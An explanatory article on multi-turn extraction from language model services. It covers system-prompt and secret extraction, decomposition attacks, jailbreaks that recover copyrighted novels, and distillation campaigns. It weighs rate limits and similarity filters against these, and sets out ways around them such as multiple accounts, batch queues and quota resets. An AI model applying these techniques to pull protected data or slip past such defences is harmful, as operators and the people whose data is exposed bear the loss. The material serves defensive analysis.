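# Rate limits and repetition filters against multi-turn information extraction from language model services

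## What is extracted over many turns, and what the two limits count

A language model service lets people send text to a model running on someone else's computers and get text back, through a chat page or a programming interface. The company that runs the service usually wants to protect some information, such as its confidential instructions, its customers' documents, knowledge that could be used to do harm, and the workings of the model. Multi-turn extraction means obtaining such information through a series of requests, each of which yields part of it.

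Suppose an office assistant has the plans for a surprise staff party and an instruction not to name the restaurant. An employee asks whether the place is within walking distance of the station. Later the employee asks whether it has parking, whether it caters for vegetarians, and whether people should bring a coat for the terrace. A helpful assistant answers all four questions without naming the restaurant. But if the town has sixteen restaurants and each answer rules out half of those still possible, only one remains after the fourth.

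A service can use two simple limits to hinder extraction. A query cap restricts how many requests or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) one account may use in a given period. A similarity filter blocks or flags requests that closely resemble earlier ones. How effective either limit is depends on how many requests the extraction needs, which ranges from a handful to millions.

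### Requests, conversations and accounts

A request is one submission to the service, which the service either answers or blocks. A turn is a request together with its reply. A conversation is a series of turns in which the model receives the earlier turns along with each new request. When a user opens a new conversation, the model normally receives none of the turns from previous ones. An account is the identity under which the service logs and bills requests. One person may hold several accounts, and an office may share one.

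A stateless defence judges each request alone. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), most services refuse harmful tasks this way. A stateful defence judges a request together with earlier ones. In the version described in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a buffer of one user's past queries and responses under a stable account, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

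This only works if the service groups the requests correctly. Sun and colleagues use the term linkable group for the set of requests that the service can tell come from the same user. If one attacker's requests end up in several groups, the attack may get through. If the service puts different users' requests in one group, harmless requests can look like parts of an attack and cause a false block, in which the defence stops a legitimate request or user.

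### Four targets

The party plans sat in the model's context, the text that the service gives the model along with the user's request. The context also includes the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, simulated an attack on an assistant with access to a company's documents and email. In one case the attacker rebuilt a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. In another, about *n* yes/no questions were enough to recover a secret of *n* bits, such as an access key, more than 99% of the time. The deployment was hypothetical, and an attacker would need more questions against a real assistant that refused some or answered them wrongly. System prompts can take fewer turns to extract. *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting them from all 41 models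 tested, by single-turn or multi-turn questioning, although its results table scores the recoveries by how well separate attempts agree with one another.

The second target is an answer that the service refuses to give whole. A decomposition attack splits a task the service would refuse into requests it allows, then combines the answers elsewhere. Sun and colleagues built 91 such tasks, which together need 365 separate pieces of functionality, or about four requests per task. Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls per task and tried several kinds of attack on fifty biosecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time. The best jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, raised that to 18.7%, and the best decomposition attack raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing may account for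 some of the gain. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions even when asked directly, jailbreaks did slightly better than decomposition.

Training data that the model has memorised takes more work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked each to carry on, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models complied at once. For the other two the researchers first had to find a jailbreak, by trying variations of the opening request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter novel, in August and September 2025, their runs came out like this:

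| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of continuing | Share of the novel recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

Each row is a single run with its own settings, so the table does not rank the models by risk. The table also shows cases favourable to extraction, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. How the runs used their requests matters for a cap. GPT-4.1 took thousands of attempts to get started and then refused to continue after the first chapter. The other three models mostly kept answering near-identical requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an older, equally repetitive attack, which sent ChatGPT one odd prompt many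 times and searched the replies for the small fraction that the model had copied from its training data.

The largest counts come from attempts to copy the model itself. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, and sometimes on its protected reasoning, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the model's internal record for working through a task. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes campaigns of 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI put the volume at billions of tokens over millions of requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer methods cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

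Because these extractions need such different numbers of requests, the same cap can have almost no effect on one and make another impractical. A limit of a hundred requests a day wouldn't hinder someone who needs four or twelve. It would spread the longest of the Harry Potter runs over five days, and the jailbreak would take another three. One account would need more than 350 years to complete 13 million exchanges.

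### Forcing an answer and inferring one

In the party example, the assistant never breaks its instruction, at least on a literal reading. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this kind of case and distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first, called a security adversary, tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. Each question has a set of impermissible replies, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's reply is in that set and 0 otherwise.

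The second, an inferential adversary, wants to know something and does not care whether the model ever says it. Someone who plans to defraud old people can ask which scams are common and how people come to trust one another. A worried relative might ask the same things, and the replies are fine. The score in this case is a matter of degree. It compares how strongly the attacker believes the correct forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

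leakage = *p*(after) × log₂( *p*(after) ÷ *p*(before) )

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. The employee began with a 1 in 16 chance of naming the restaurant and ended certain, so the result is 1 × log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The factor in front of the logarithm, the attacker's final confidence, discounts gains that leave the attacker very unsure. Going from 10% to 90% confidence and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but the first comes to about 2.9 bits and the second to about 0.03.

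The distinction matters for defence because an output filter may catch a forbidden output before it leaves the service, but an inferential attacker never needs such an output. An attack can take many turns without being inferential. Some jailbreaks begin with harmless talk and escalate within one conversation, and Glukhov and colleagues still count them as forcing because they end with the model producing something it should not. Their decomposition attack puts its questions in separate conversations and has no such final step.

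They tested it on 744 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that at least one safety filter flagged as dangerous, with a limit of six interactions per question. On average, the decomposition attack gained more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak, and set off the filters less often. It often needed fewer than six interactions. When it failed, some sub-questions lacked the context needed to answer them. Others asked for the forbidden fact outright, since a question about a single number may not split into useful parts.

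Two of the four targets each fit one of the two attackers, and the other two are harder to classify. Reciting a novel is forcing, because each passage is protected text. A decomposition attack is inference by design. Extracting a secret from the context can be either, depending on whether the attacker gets the model to quote the document or only to answer questions about it. Distillation fits worst, because the operator may be willing to give each reply to a paying customer but objects to the use of millions of them together.

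### A count and a comparison

A query cap counts an account's requests or tokens, and an account that reaches its allowance has to wait for the next period. The count doesn't depend on content, so a greeting uses as much of the allowance as a question about the party, or slightly less if the cap is on tokens. Most operators would want a cap even if nobody tried to extract anything, because the hardware can handle only so many requests at a time, each one costs money to answer, and a few heavy users could otherwise crowd out the rest. An operator who sets the cap for those reasons may well allow more requests or tokens than an extraction needs.

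A similarity filter compares each new request with a record of earlier ones, and blocks or flags it if the match is too close or if there are too many close matches. The idea is that an attacker who searches by trial and error tends to send many small variations of one request. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, treats this filtering as one form of what it calls unwanted input series handling. It recommends comparing each request with others across a whole time window, not just with the previous one, to make it harder to hide probing among unrelated requests.

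Both limits are stateful, but the cap stores only a number and the filter stores only text, so neither measures what the attacker has learned. The employee who worked out the restaurant made four requests, about trains, parking, food and coats. A colleague who asks forty times in slightly different words whether to bring a coat uses ten times as much of the allowance, probably sets off the filter, and learns one bit at most. A direct measure would be better, but it is hard to build because the leakage formula requires *p*(before), and the service cannot look up what a user already knew.

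### What OWASP expects of a rate limit

OWASP lists rate limiting as a primary control against many attacks that work by using a model, but says only that it slows attacks down and raises their cost, which gives the defender time to notice. The guidance recommends a cap on each user, API key or session, or on each network address or device fingerprint where the service has no reliable login. It adds an overall cap across all users to weaken attacks spread across several accounts. The service should log anyone who goes over a limit, and perhaps investigate. Some systems, such as one that helps dispatch ambulances, need an exemption.

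According to the guidance, operators should judge whether a cap is tight enough by estimating how many requests an attack needs and how long they would take at the capped rate. For example, an attack of 10,000 interactions at one per minute takes about a week (167 hours). That delay may reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, especially if someone is watching for the attack.

The example makes the cap look more effective than it is. According to the same guidance, attempts to extract sensitive training data typically take dozens to hundreds of inputs, and attackers can often use ready-made ones without trial and error. At one request per minute, three hundred inputs take five hours, and the four requests of an average task in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues take four minutes. OWASP acknowledges that a limit does not affect attacks needing one or a few tries, and that attackers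 can get round it through parallel access. The cap could be tightened further, but one request per minute is already slow for an ordinary chat, and OWASP warns that lower limits can degrade the service for its intended users.

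## How many questions an extraction needs, and how long a query cap makes it take

In OWASP's example, 10,000 interactions at one per minute take about a week. To repeat that calculation for a real service, an operator needs better values for both numbers. The rate a cap allows depends on how the service enforces it, and the number of questions depends on how much there is to find out and how much each answer reveals.

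### Bursts and refills

Operators often enforce a cap with an algorithm called the token bucket. The tokens are credits that requests use up, not the word fragments that models read. The operator sets how many credits the bucket can hold and how fast new ones arrive.

In this example, a bucket holds at most ten credits and gains one every six seconds. A new user starts with a full bucket and sends ten requests in the first second. The service answers all ten and removes a credit for each. It refuses an eleventh request because no credits are left, typically returning HTTP error 429 ("Too Many Requests"). In the basic algorithm, a refusal carries no penalty. Six seconds later the bucket gains a credit, and the service will answer one more request. If the user then leaves for a minute, the bucket refills to ten credits and gains no more, even if the user stays away for a week.

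In *t* minutes, then, the service answers at most the capacity plus *t* times the refill rate. Turned round, this gives the shortest time in which a user can get *N* answers:

time = (*N* − capacity) ÷ refill rate

In the example, ten or fewer requests go through without delay, 30 take two minutes, and 600 take 59 minutes. The operator could shrink the bucket to a single credit, but then the service would refuse a correction sent right after a question. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which documents the caps on the company's API, describes a token bucket of this kind and notes that a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one per second.

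### Daily quotas and limits on tokens

The bucket above would allow a patient user 14,410 requests in a day. An operator who wants a lower daily total can add a quota, a counter that resets at a fixed hour. Google resets the daily request quotas for its Gemini models at midnight Pacific time. A fixed reset leaves a small gap, because a user with a quota of 100 can send 100 requests just before midnight and another 100 just after. A rolling window closes this gap by counting the requests from the previous 24 hours each time a new one arrives. Google uses a ten-minute rolling window for a separate limit on spending.

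A request limit counts a one-word answer the same as a ten-page answer. Services therefore also limit tokens (here meaning word fragments), and the user has to stop when either allowance runs out. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of a user allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would use up the request allowance but only 2,000 of the tokens.

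A token limit restricts long conversations more than short ones, because every request counts the earlier turns again. If each turn adds 200 tokens, a conversation of 29 turns uses about 87,000 tokens in total, while one of 572 turns uses almost 33 million. An attacker can avoid most of this usage by storing the answers elsewhere and opening a new conversation for each question. The service also may not count the repeated text. By default, Anthropic excludes cached input, which is text it has already processed and kept for reuse. With 80% of the input cached, a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute allows 10 million.

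### What the large services allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both sort customers into tiers by their history and spending. These are the lowest and highest tiers with published standard limits for paying customers, for Claude Fable 5.2 at Anthropic and for the Astra, Sol and Terra models at OpenAI:

| Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly ceiling on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 |
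| Anthropic, Scale | 13,000 | 4,000,000 in, 800,000 out | $200,000 |
| OpenAI, Build | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 |
| OpenAI, Grow | 15,000 | 40,000,000 | $200,000 |

New Anthropic customers may start with lower limits than these. Google shows its request limits only inside each customer's account, but it publishes its spending limits. As of July 2026, its first paid tier allowed $10 in any ten minutes and $250 a month.

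At the rate Anthropic's Start allowance permits, a thousand requests would take 15 seconds. An attacker who chooses each question after reading the last answer must wait for each reply. At three seconds per reply, a thousand questions take 50 minutes, so the attacker never reaches the request cap. These limits suit companies that build products on the models and may have thousands of users of their own.

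That also means the provider is counting the wrong thing for an operator who worries about a single curious employee. OpenAI sets its limits for each organisation and project, and says explicitly that it doesn't set them for each user. If an office assistant sends everybody's questions through one account, the provider sees one busy customer. OpenAI advises operators to set their own limit for each user by the day, week or month, with either a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. (One user with several accounts is a separate problem.)

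Daily quotas in the hundreds exist, mostly for non-paying users. A reply to ScarletMarines in *Reached the Rate Limit AGAIN*, a thread on Google's developer forum, listed the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at 250 requests a day on the free tier and 10,000 on the first paid tier. A quota of 100 a day would be strict by comparison, though perhaps tolerable for an internal assistant that most people use a few times a day.

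### The fewest questions that can work

In the party example, four yes/no answers identified one restaurant out of sixteen. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, extends that count to answers that reveal less than one bit and to attackers who accept some chance of error.

Suppose there are *K* possible secrets, all equally likely as far as the attacker knows. The attacker's uncertainty is then log₂ *K* bits, or 4 bits for the sixteen restaurants. After *N* answers, the attacker guesses the secret and is wrong with probability ε.

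Each answer can supply only so much. The leak per answer is the most information, in bits, that one answer can add about the protected information, so *N* answers add at most *N* times the leak. This remains true if the attacker picks each question in the light of earlier answers, because the definition already allows for the best question available at any point. (Information here means the average fall in the attacker's uncertainty. The score that Glukhov and colleagues use is slightly different.)

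If the attacker's guess is usually right, little uncertainty can remain. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain why by splitting the remaining uncertainty into two parts. The first is whether the guess is correct, which contributes at most 1 bit. The second is what remains unknown once that is settled. This is zero if the guess is correct and at most log₂ *K* bits if it is wrong, which happens a fraction ε of the time. The total is therefore at most 1 + ε log₂ *K* bits.

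The attacker began with log₂ *K* bits of uncertainty and the answers removed at most *N* × leak, so

log₂ *K* − *N* × leak ≤ 1 + ε log₂ *K*

which rearranges to

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ *K* − 1) ÷ leak per answer

No attacker can succeed with fewer questions than the inequality requires, however well chosen they are. Asking that many doesn't guarantee success, because most people don't ask the best possible questions.

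### A nine-digit code

Suppose an assistant's context contains a nine-digit access code, and the attacker wants to be 99% sure of it. There are a billion possible codes, so log₂ *K* is about 29.9 bits, and the numerator is 0.99 × 29.9 − 1, or 28.6.

The attacker needs at least 29 questions if each answer leaks 1 bit, as a truthful yes or no can. The minimum rises to 572 if each answer leaks 0.05 bits, which is about what a yes/no answer leaks when it is right only 63% of the time and its errors are random. Under a quota of 100 requests a day, the first extraction can finish on the day it starts, but the second can't finish before the sixth day. If the quota resets at midnight, an attacker who starts just before one midnight and finishes just after another can complete the second extraction in little more than four days.

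The true minimum is slightly higher than the formula gives. Twenty-nine yes/no answers have about 537 million patterns, so they can't identify more than 54% of a billion codes, and the attacker needs a thirtieth question. The formula's result is too low because the derivation rounded the first part of the remaining uncertainty up to a full bit. With the exact value, the minimum is 30 questions at 1 bit and 591 at 0.05 bits. The second extraction still can't end before the sixth day.

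The attacker's circumstances change these numbers more than the rounding does. Some attackers may accept even odds of finding the code, and others may already know part of it. If the lock allows twenty tries, the attacker only needs a shortlist of twenty codes that includes the right one. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for approximate answers that covers this case by dividing *K* by the length of the shortlist.

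| What the attacker needs | Least questions at 1 bit | Least questions at 0.05 bits | Earliest finish at 0.05 bits and 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code, with 1% error | 29 | 572 | Sixth day |
| A shortlist of twenty, with 1% error | 25 | 487 | Fifth day |
| The code, with 50% error | 14 | 279 | Third day |
| The last four digits only, with 1% error | 13 | 244 | Third day |

An operator who controls the code can make it longer, but each extra digit adds only about 66 questions at a leak of 0.05 bits per question, or two thirds of a day. Halving the leak doubles the whole count. These minimums are guarantees only if the operator knows an upper limit on the leak, and an assistant that answers freely has no obvious limit. If it recites the code when asked, the leak is 29.9 bits and the attacker needs one question.

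Limiting output tokens does limit how much can leak, since a short reply can take only so many forms, but the limit is far too high to protect a code. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to 16.6 bits per token, so nine digits would fit into two tokens.

### Counts from an experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of questions an attack needs varies with how much information each answer leaks. They attacked seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract the system prompt, jailbreak the model, or recover articles that the researchers had trained a model to forget, which is called relearning. For system prompts and forgotten articles, an attempt succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 for overlap with the original. Each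 attack stopped after 2,000 queries if it hadn't succeeded.

The researchers also varied what the attacker could see. An attack took about a thousand queries when only the text of the answer was visible, about a hundred when token probabilities (the model's numerical scores for the possible next tokens) were visible too, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. These figures are rough, since the paper elsewhere puts the reduction in queries from showing both probabilities and reasoning at about tenfold. The query ceiling may also have lowered the largest figure, because a run that needed 5,000 queries would have been stopped before it reached that number.

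Under a quota of 100 queries a day, a thousand queries take ten days, a hundred take one day, and a few dozen take less than a day. Displaying token probabilities therefore shortens an extraction about as much as raising the daily quota from 100 to 1,000. A 90% quota cut would inconvenience nearly everyone, but hiding token probabilities would affect only a few developers. Other ways to reduce the information leaked per answer are more inconvenient for users.

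The three levels fit a broader pattern in which attacks that adapted to the model's replies needed a number of queries roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On a log-log plot, exact inverse proportion gives a slope of −1, and the seven models had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only rephrased a starting prompt, without using the replies, took far more queries. Their slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26, so a larger leak did little to reduce the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the slopes for adaptive attacks differs significantly from −1. Their table has one exception, a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1 on one task, but chance alone would produce about one such value across seven models and three tasks.

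I would be wary of carrying the measured leak over to the nine-digit code, even so.

The experiment measured how much a reply reveals about whether the attack has worked, not how much of the secret the reply contains. Kaneko and Baldwin used three methods, each designed to give a lower bound on the leak, and kept the largest result, so the estimates err on the low side. The estimates are good enough for comparing settings, but an operator who wants a guaranteed delay needs an upper bound.

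### A minimum that is too high for a yes/no fact

Alongside the experiment, Kaneko and Baldwin propose a simpler formula, which they present as a minimum for any kind of secret:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) ÷ leak per answer

The numerator now depends only on the error rate the attacker will tolerate, not on the number of possible secrets. At 1% error, it is 6.64 bits whether the secret is a code with a billion possible values or the answer to a yes/no question.

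An employee asks whether the company is about to close an office, and the assistant truthfully says yes. That answer leaks 1 bit, which is all the employee needs, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven questions. The formula can't be right, because it requires 6.64 bits to learn a yes/no fact that contains only 1 bit. An operator who relied on it might set a cap of six questions and consider the fact safe, even though the first answer would reveal it.

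The last step of the proof is wrong. The preceding lines establish that the answers must supply at least the attacker's starting uncertainty minus log₂(1/ε). It doesn't follow that they must supply at least log₂(1/ε), as the proof concludes.

Fano's inequality passes the same test, but the form used for the nine-digit code gives no useful minimum for two possibilities, because it puts the minimum at −0.01 questions. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this case and recommend keeping the exact value that the derivation rounds up to 1 bit. At 1% error the exact value is 0.08 bits, so the answers must supply at least 0.92 bits, and one clear answer is enough.

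The simpler formula works better when the answers are noisy. If each answer is right 63% of the time and the errors are independent, an attacker can ask repeatedly and take the majority answer, and the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to log(1/ε). But the formula still doesn't give the minimum. For 1% error its result is 135 answers, while a majority vote needs only about 80. The exact version of Fano's inequality gives a valid lower bound of 19, well below what this attacker needs.

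For the nine-digit code, the formula instead gives minimums that are too low, 7 and 133 questions rather than 29 and 572. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the Fano form, for secrets with many possible values, and then simplify it to the shorter formula when *K* is large. That simplification is valid, but it leaves out most of the protection that a long secret provides. An operator should use the Fano form, with the exact value when there are only a few possibilities.

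### Extractions that take a few turns

Many extractions need so few requests that the formulas hardly matter. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024), Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues tested ten models that answered questions about news, medical, legal and financial documents. They counted an attempt as a success if the model revealed its instructions, its documents or both. The first of the attacker's two turns combined an ordinary question with a demand for the hidden text, and succeeded 17.7% of the time. The second objected to the model's reply and repeated the demand, which raised the success rate to 86.2%. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%.

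The content of the second request mattered as much as making one. In a smaller trial, repeating the demand without the objection succeeded 47.2% of the time on the second turn, compared with 86.5% when the attacker also objected. Models often defer to a user who insists the model is wrong. A combination of defences lowered the attack's average success rate against the closed models to 5.3%. It included instructions to refuse such demands and a second model that rewrote the user's question, but no limit on the number of requests.

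These models are old, but the results of *Just Ask* suggest that newer ones are still vulnerable. Extraction can take even fewer requests. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) recovered personal data from an agent's memory after a single query, with an average of 5.45 tries to pick out the correct value.

Such small counts are compatible with Fano's inequality because each answer leaks many bits. Balashov and colleagues estimate the number of prompts by dividing the size of the secret by the bits each answer yields. If English text carries about one bit per letter, the 500-word report in their simulation held about 2,500 bits, and an attacker who rebuilt most of it in twenty turns got more than 100 bits per answer. Recovering as much through yes/no questions, which yield at most one bit each, would have taken over two thousand turns.

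A query cap can't stop an extraction that takes two turns, or twenty, unless it allows fewer requests than an ordinary user needs for a single conversation. Even a cap of one request per person would not have reduced the first turn's 17.7% success rate. To protect a secret that can be extracted in so few turns, the operator has to make the model reveal less or keep the secret out of its context.

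### Extractions that run to millions of tokens

The 2023 attack on ChatGPT's training data relied on a large number of requests. Ahmed and colleagues needed far fewer because they targeted thirteen particular books. They couldn't get any of the four models to start reproducing one of them, *The Duchess War*. When a model did comply, the cost depended on the provider's prices, the number of requests and the length of the replies.

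Other researchers still work in bulk. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* — 

a critique published in 2026 of one such experiment — estimates that it drew about 810 million output tokens from a single model, by generating the equivalent of 81 books a hundred times each. The critique also faults the experiment for not reporting what this cost, since cost largely decides whether an extraction is practical.

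The time needed to collect 810 million tokens depends on which limit applies. Anthropic's Start tier allows 100,000 output tokens per minute, and at that rate the job would take about five and a half days. The monthly spending limit of $500 would extend it to more than sixteen months, because the job costs $8,100 at an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens. With a quota of 100 requests a day and 1,000 tokens in each reply, it would take 22 years.

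The spending ceiling looks like the best of these for a commercial service because it restricts users who want millions of replies and hardly affects small customers, although it rises as a customer spends. At OpenAI, a customer who has bought $500 of credit in total moves automatically to the Grow tier, which has a ceiling of $200,000 a month and 40 million tokens per minute. At that rate, 810 million tokens take about twenty minutes. Google's top tier requires $1,000 of spending and 30 days since the first payment. Spending more doesn't shorten that wait, at least for a single account.

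Bulk extraction is also unlike guessing a code because the attacker seldom needs one answer before asking the next question. The attacker can therefore submit all the requests together through a batch interface, which is meant for large jobs that can wait. Anthropic's Start tier allows 200,000 batch requests in the queue, under limits separate from the ordinary ones. An operator who caps live requests to slow bulk extraction has to cap the batch queue too.

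Suppose a cap has held an attacker to half of the answers by the time someone notices. For the nine-digit code, half of the information still leaves around 31,600 candidates, which is too many for a lock that allows twenty tries. The cap has worked completely, provided that the operator then changes the code or blocks the attacker. But someone copying a model or a library of books can already use the half they have. In that case, a cap reduces the loss roughly in proportion to the answers it withholds, from the first day, whether or not anyone is monitoring for attacks.

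## How a similarity filter decides that a question is a repeat

The jailbreak that got GPT-4.1 to begin reproducing the Harry Potter novel took 5,179 attempts, all variations of one opening request. A query cap counts these like any other requests, but a similarity filter can identify them as repeats if it can measure how alike two texts are.

### From text to a count of matches

A neural network called an embedding model turns each request into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

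similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The dot product *a* · *b* multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an embedding model gives these vectors to three requests about the staff party:

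| Request | Vector | Length | Similarity to the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people bring a coat? | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Will we need coats? | (4, 4, 2) | 6 | 0.93 |
| Does the place have parking? | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0.48 |

For the two questions about coats, *a* · *b* is 12 + 16 + 0, or 28, and the lengths multiply to 30, so the similarity is 0.93. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter counts them as a match. The parking question, at 0.48, doesn't match.

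A basic filter does the following with every request:

1. It turns the request into a vector.
2. It finds the most similar vectors among the earlier requests in a set period, called the window.
3. It counts how many of those exceed the threshold.
4. If the count reaches a set limit, it blocks the request or flags it for review. Otherwise the request goes to the model.
5. It stores the new vector.

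Suppose the limit is three matches in 24 hours. If the wordings are all similar enough, the colleague who asks about the coat forty times gets three answers, and the filter blocks the other 37 requests. If the filter also stores the requests it blocks, the colleague stays blocked for as long as they keep asking. The four questions that revealed the restaurant produce no matches.

### The origin in image recognition

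Researchers first built similarity filters to protect image classifiers, models that label pictures. An attacker wants to alter a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't see inside the model has to search for this alteration by sending many slightly different versions of the picture.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's recent pictures as vectors of 256 numbers. Their filter averages the distances from a new picture to the 50 nearest earlier ones. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

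Two existing attacks still succeeded every time. One sent about 14,700 queries and set off 288 detections, and the other sent about 325,000 and set off 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest possible rate if the filter needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its record after each detection. The attacker would need a new account after each detection, so the protection depends on how much an account costs.

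*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reduced that dependence by comparing each picture with those from all users. Its filter uses a fingerprint instead of a vector. To make the fingerprint, it cuts the picture into overlapping runs of pixel values, turns each run into a code that an attacker can't reverse, and keeps a small number of the codes, such as fifty. Two pictures match if they share more than a set number of codes. The filter detected most attacks within two to six queries.

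Blacklight rejects matching queries but doesn't ban the account, because a ban harms an innocent user more than a rejected query does, and a determined attacker can open another account. Rejection only works if the filter catches most of an attack's queries. Blacklight caught over 90% of the queries in most of the attacks tested, and no attacker who kept going after the first detection succeeded.

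Both filters depend on attack queries being much more alike than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because the final picture has to look like the original. Li and colleagues assumed that such similarity "rarely exists among benign queries", and left language to future work.

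The assumption can fail even for pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), Blacklight flagged every sequence of harmless pictures that closely resembled one another. Retuning Blacklight reduced false flags but also made it detect fewer attacks.

### Choosing a threshold, a window and a history

A lower threshold catches looser rewordings but also flags more questions that are similar only by chance. No single value suits every service, because a similarity of 0.9 may indicate a near-copy with one embedding model and only a shared topic with another. Chen and colleagues started from the rate of false blocks they would accept and set the threshold so that the filter would flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary pictures sent in random order. An operator can do the same with a sample of harmless requests, but the sample has to resemble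 the service's real traffic.

The limit on matches determines how soon the filter reacts. A limit of one stops the second version of a request. Chen and colleagues averaged over 50 neighbours, so their filter can't stop anything before the fifty-first request. This matters for language models because the tasks in the benchmark of decomposition attacks need only about four requests each. With a limit of three matches, the filter would block only the fourth request, even if all four were near-copies.

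A longer window catches slower attacks but also includes more innocent matches. If an employee asks for the same sales summary every Monday, a 24-hour window never contains two of the requests. A 30-day window contains three earlier requests by the fourth Monday, so a limit of three would block the fourth. Long windows also take more storage and require the service to keep records of what people asked. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the history every day or two, but a patient attacker can then start again after each clearing. If the window holds a fixed number of requests instead of covering a fixed period, ordinary requests can push earlier ones out.

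The operator also has to decide whose requests to compare. On the day of the party, 30 employees each ask once whether to bring a coat. A filter that keeps a separate history for each account finds no matches, while one that keeps a single history for the whole service answers the first three and blocks the other 27. But if an attacker sends 40 versions of a request, each from a different account, only the filter with the shared history can detect the repetition.

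### Ordinary users repeat themselves

People, and especially their software, send language models near-identical text all the time, but they rarely send an image classifier many slightly altered copies of the same photograph.

Ordinary use can produce many similar requests. A shop that uses a model to sort customer reviews might send the same 200 words of instructions with every review, so its requests differ only in the last few lines. When someone presses a button to regenerate an answer, the application sends the same request again. An automated agent, a program that has a model carry out a task in steps, often resends the task and everything done so far with one new line at the end. If a filter only counts matches, the shop's thousand reviews a day will look more like a search for a jailbreak than most real extractions do.

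In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) measured how often a more careful kind of filter blocks harmless requests. It sorts requests into clusters by similarity, and once a cluster has five members, a language model reads a sample and judges whether the group is harmful. With no attack under way, the filter blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for a classifier that judged each request alone. The harmless requests came from public collections of chats, which may differ from what a business service receives.

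An operator who knows the shop's template can remove it and compare only the reviews. A company that serves thousands of such customers usually doesn't know which part of a request is the template. A filter that ignores exact repeats wouldn't flag people for regenerating an answer, but it could miss attacks like the 2023 one on ChatGPT's training data, which sent the same prompt many times.

### Many versions of one request, or many parts of one task

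A similarity filter works best against an attacker who keeps sending nearly the same request. Most automated searches for a jailbreak do this, as did the attack that got three of the models to carry on reciting the novel. The filter could also work well against yes/no questions that go through the digits of an access code, if only a word or two changes between them. Sabolić and colleagues found that clustering-based defences largely stop such repeated attempts unless the attacker adapts to them.

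The parts of a decomposed task, however, may have nothing in common except their purpose. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. One part is a script that goes through the folders on a computer. A request for that script looks nothing like a request for, say, a payment page, but it does look like a request from someone writing a backup program.

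A similarity threshold low enough to match the script with the payment page would also match either one with many ordinary programming requests. When Sun, Li and colleagues replaced their specially trained embedding model with a general one, the filter became far worse at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

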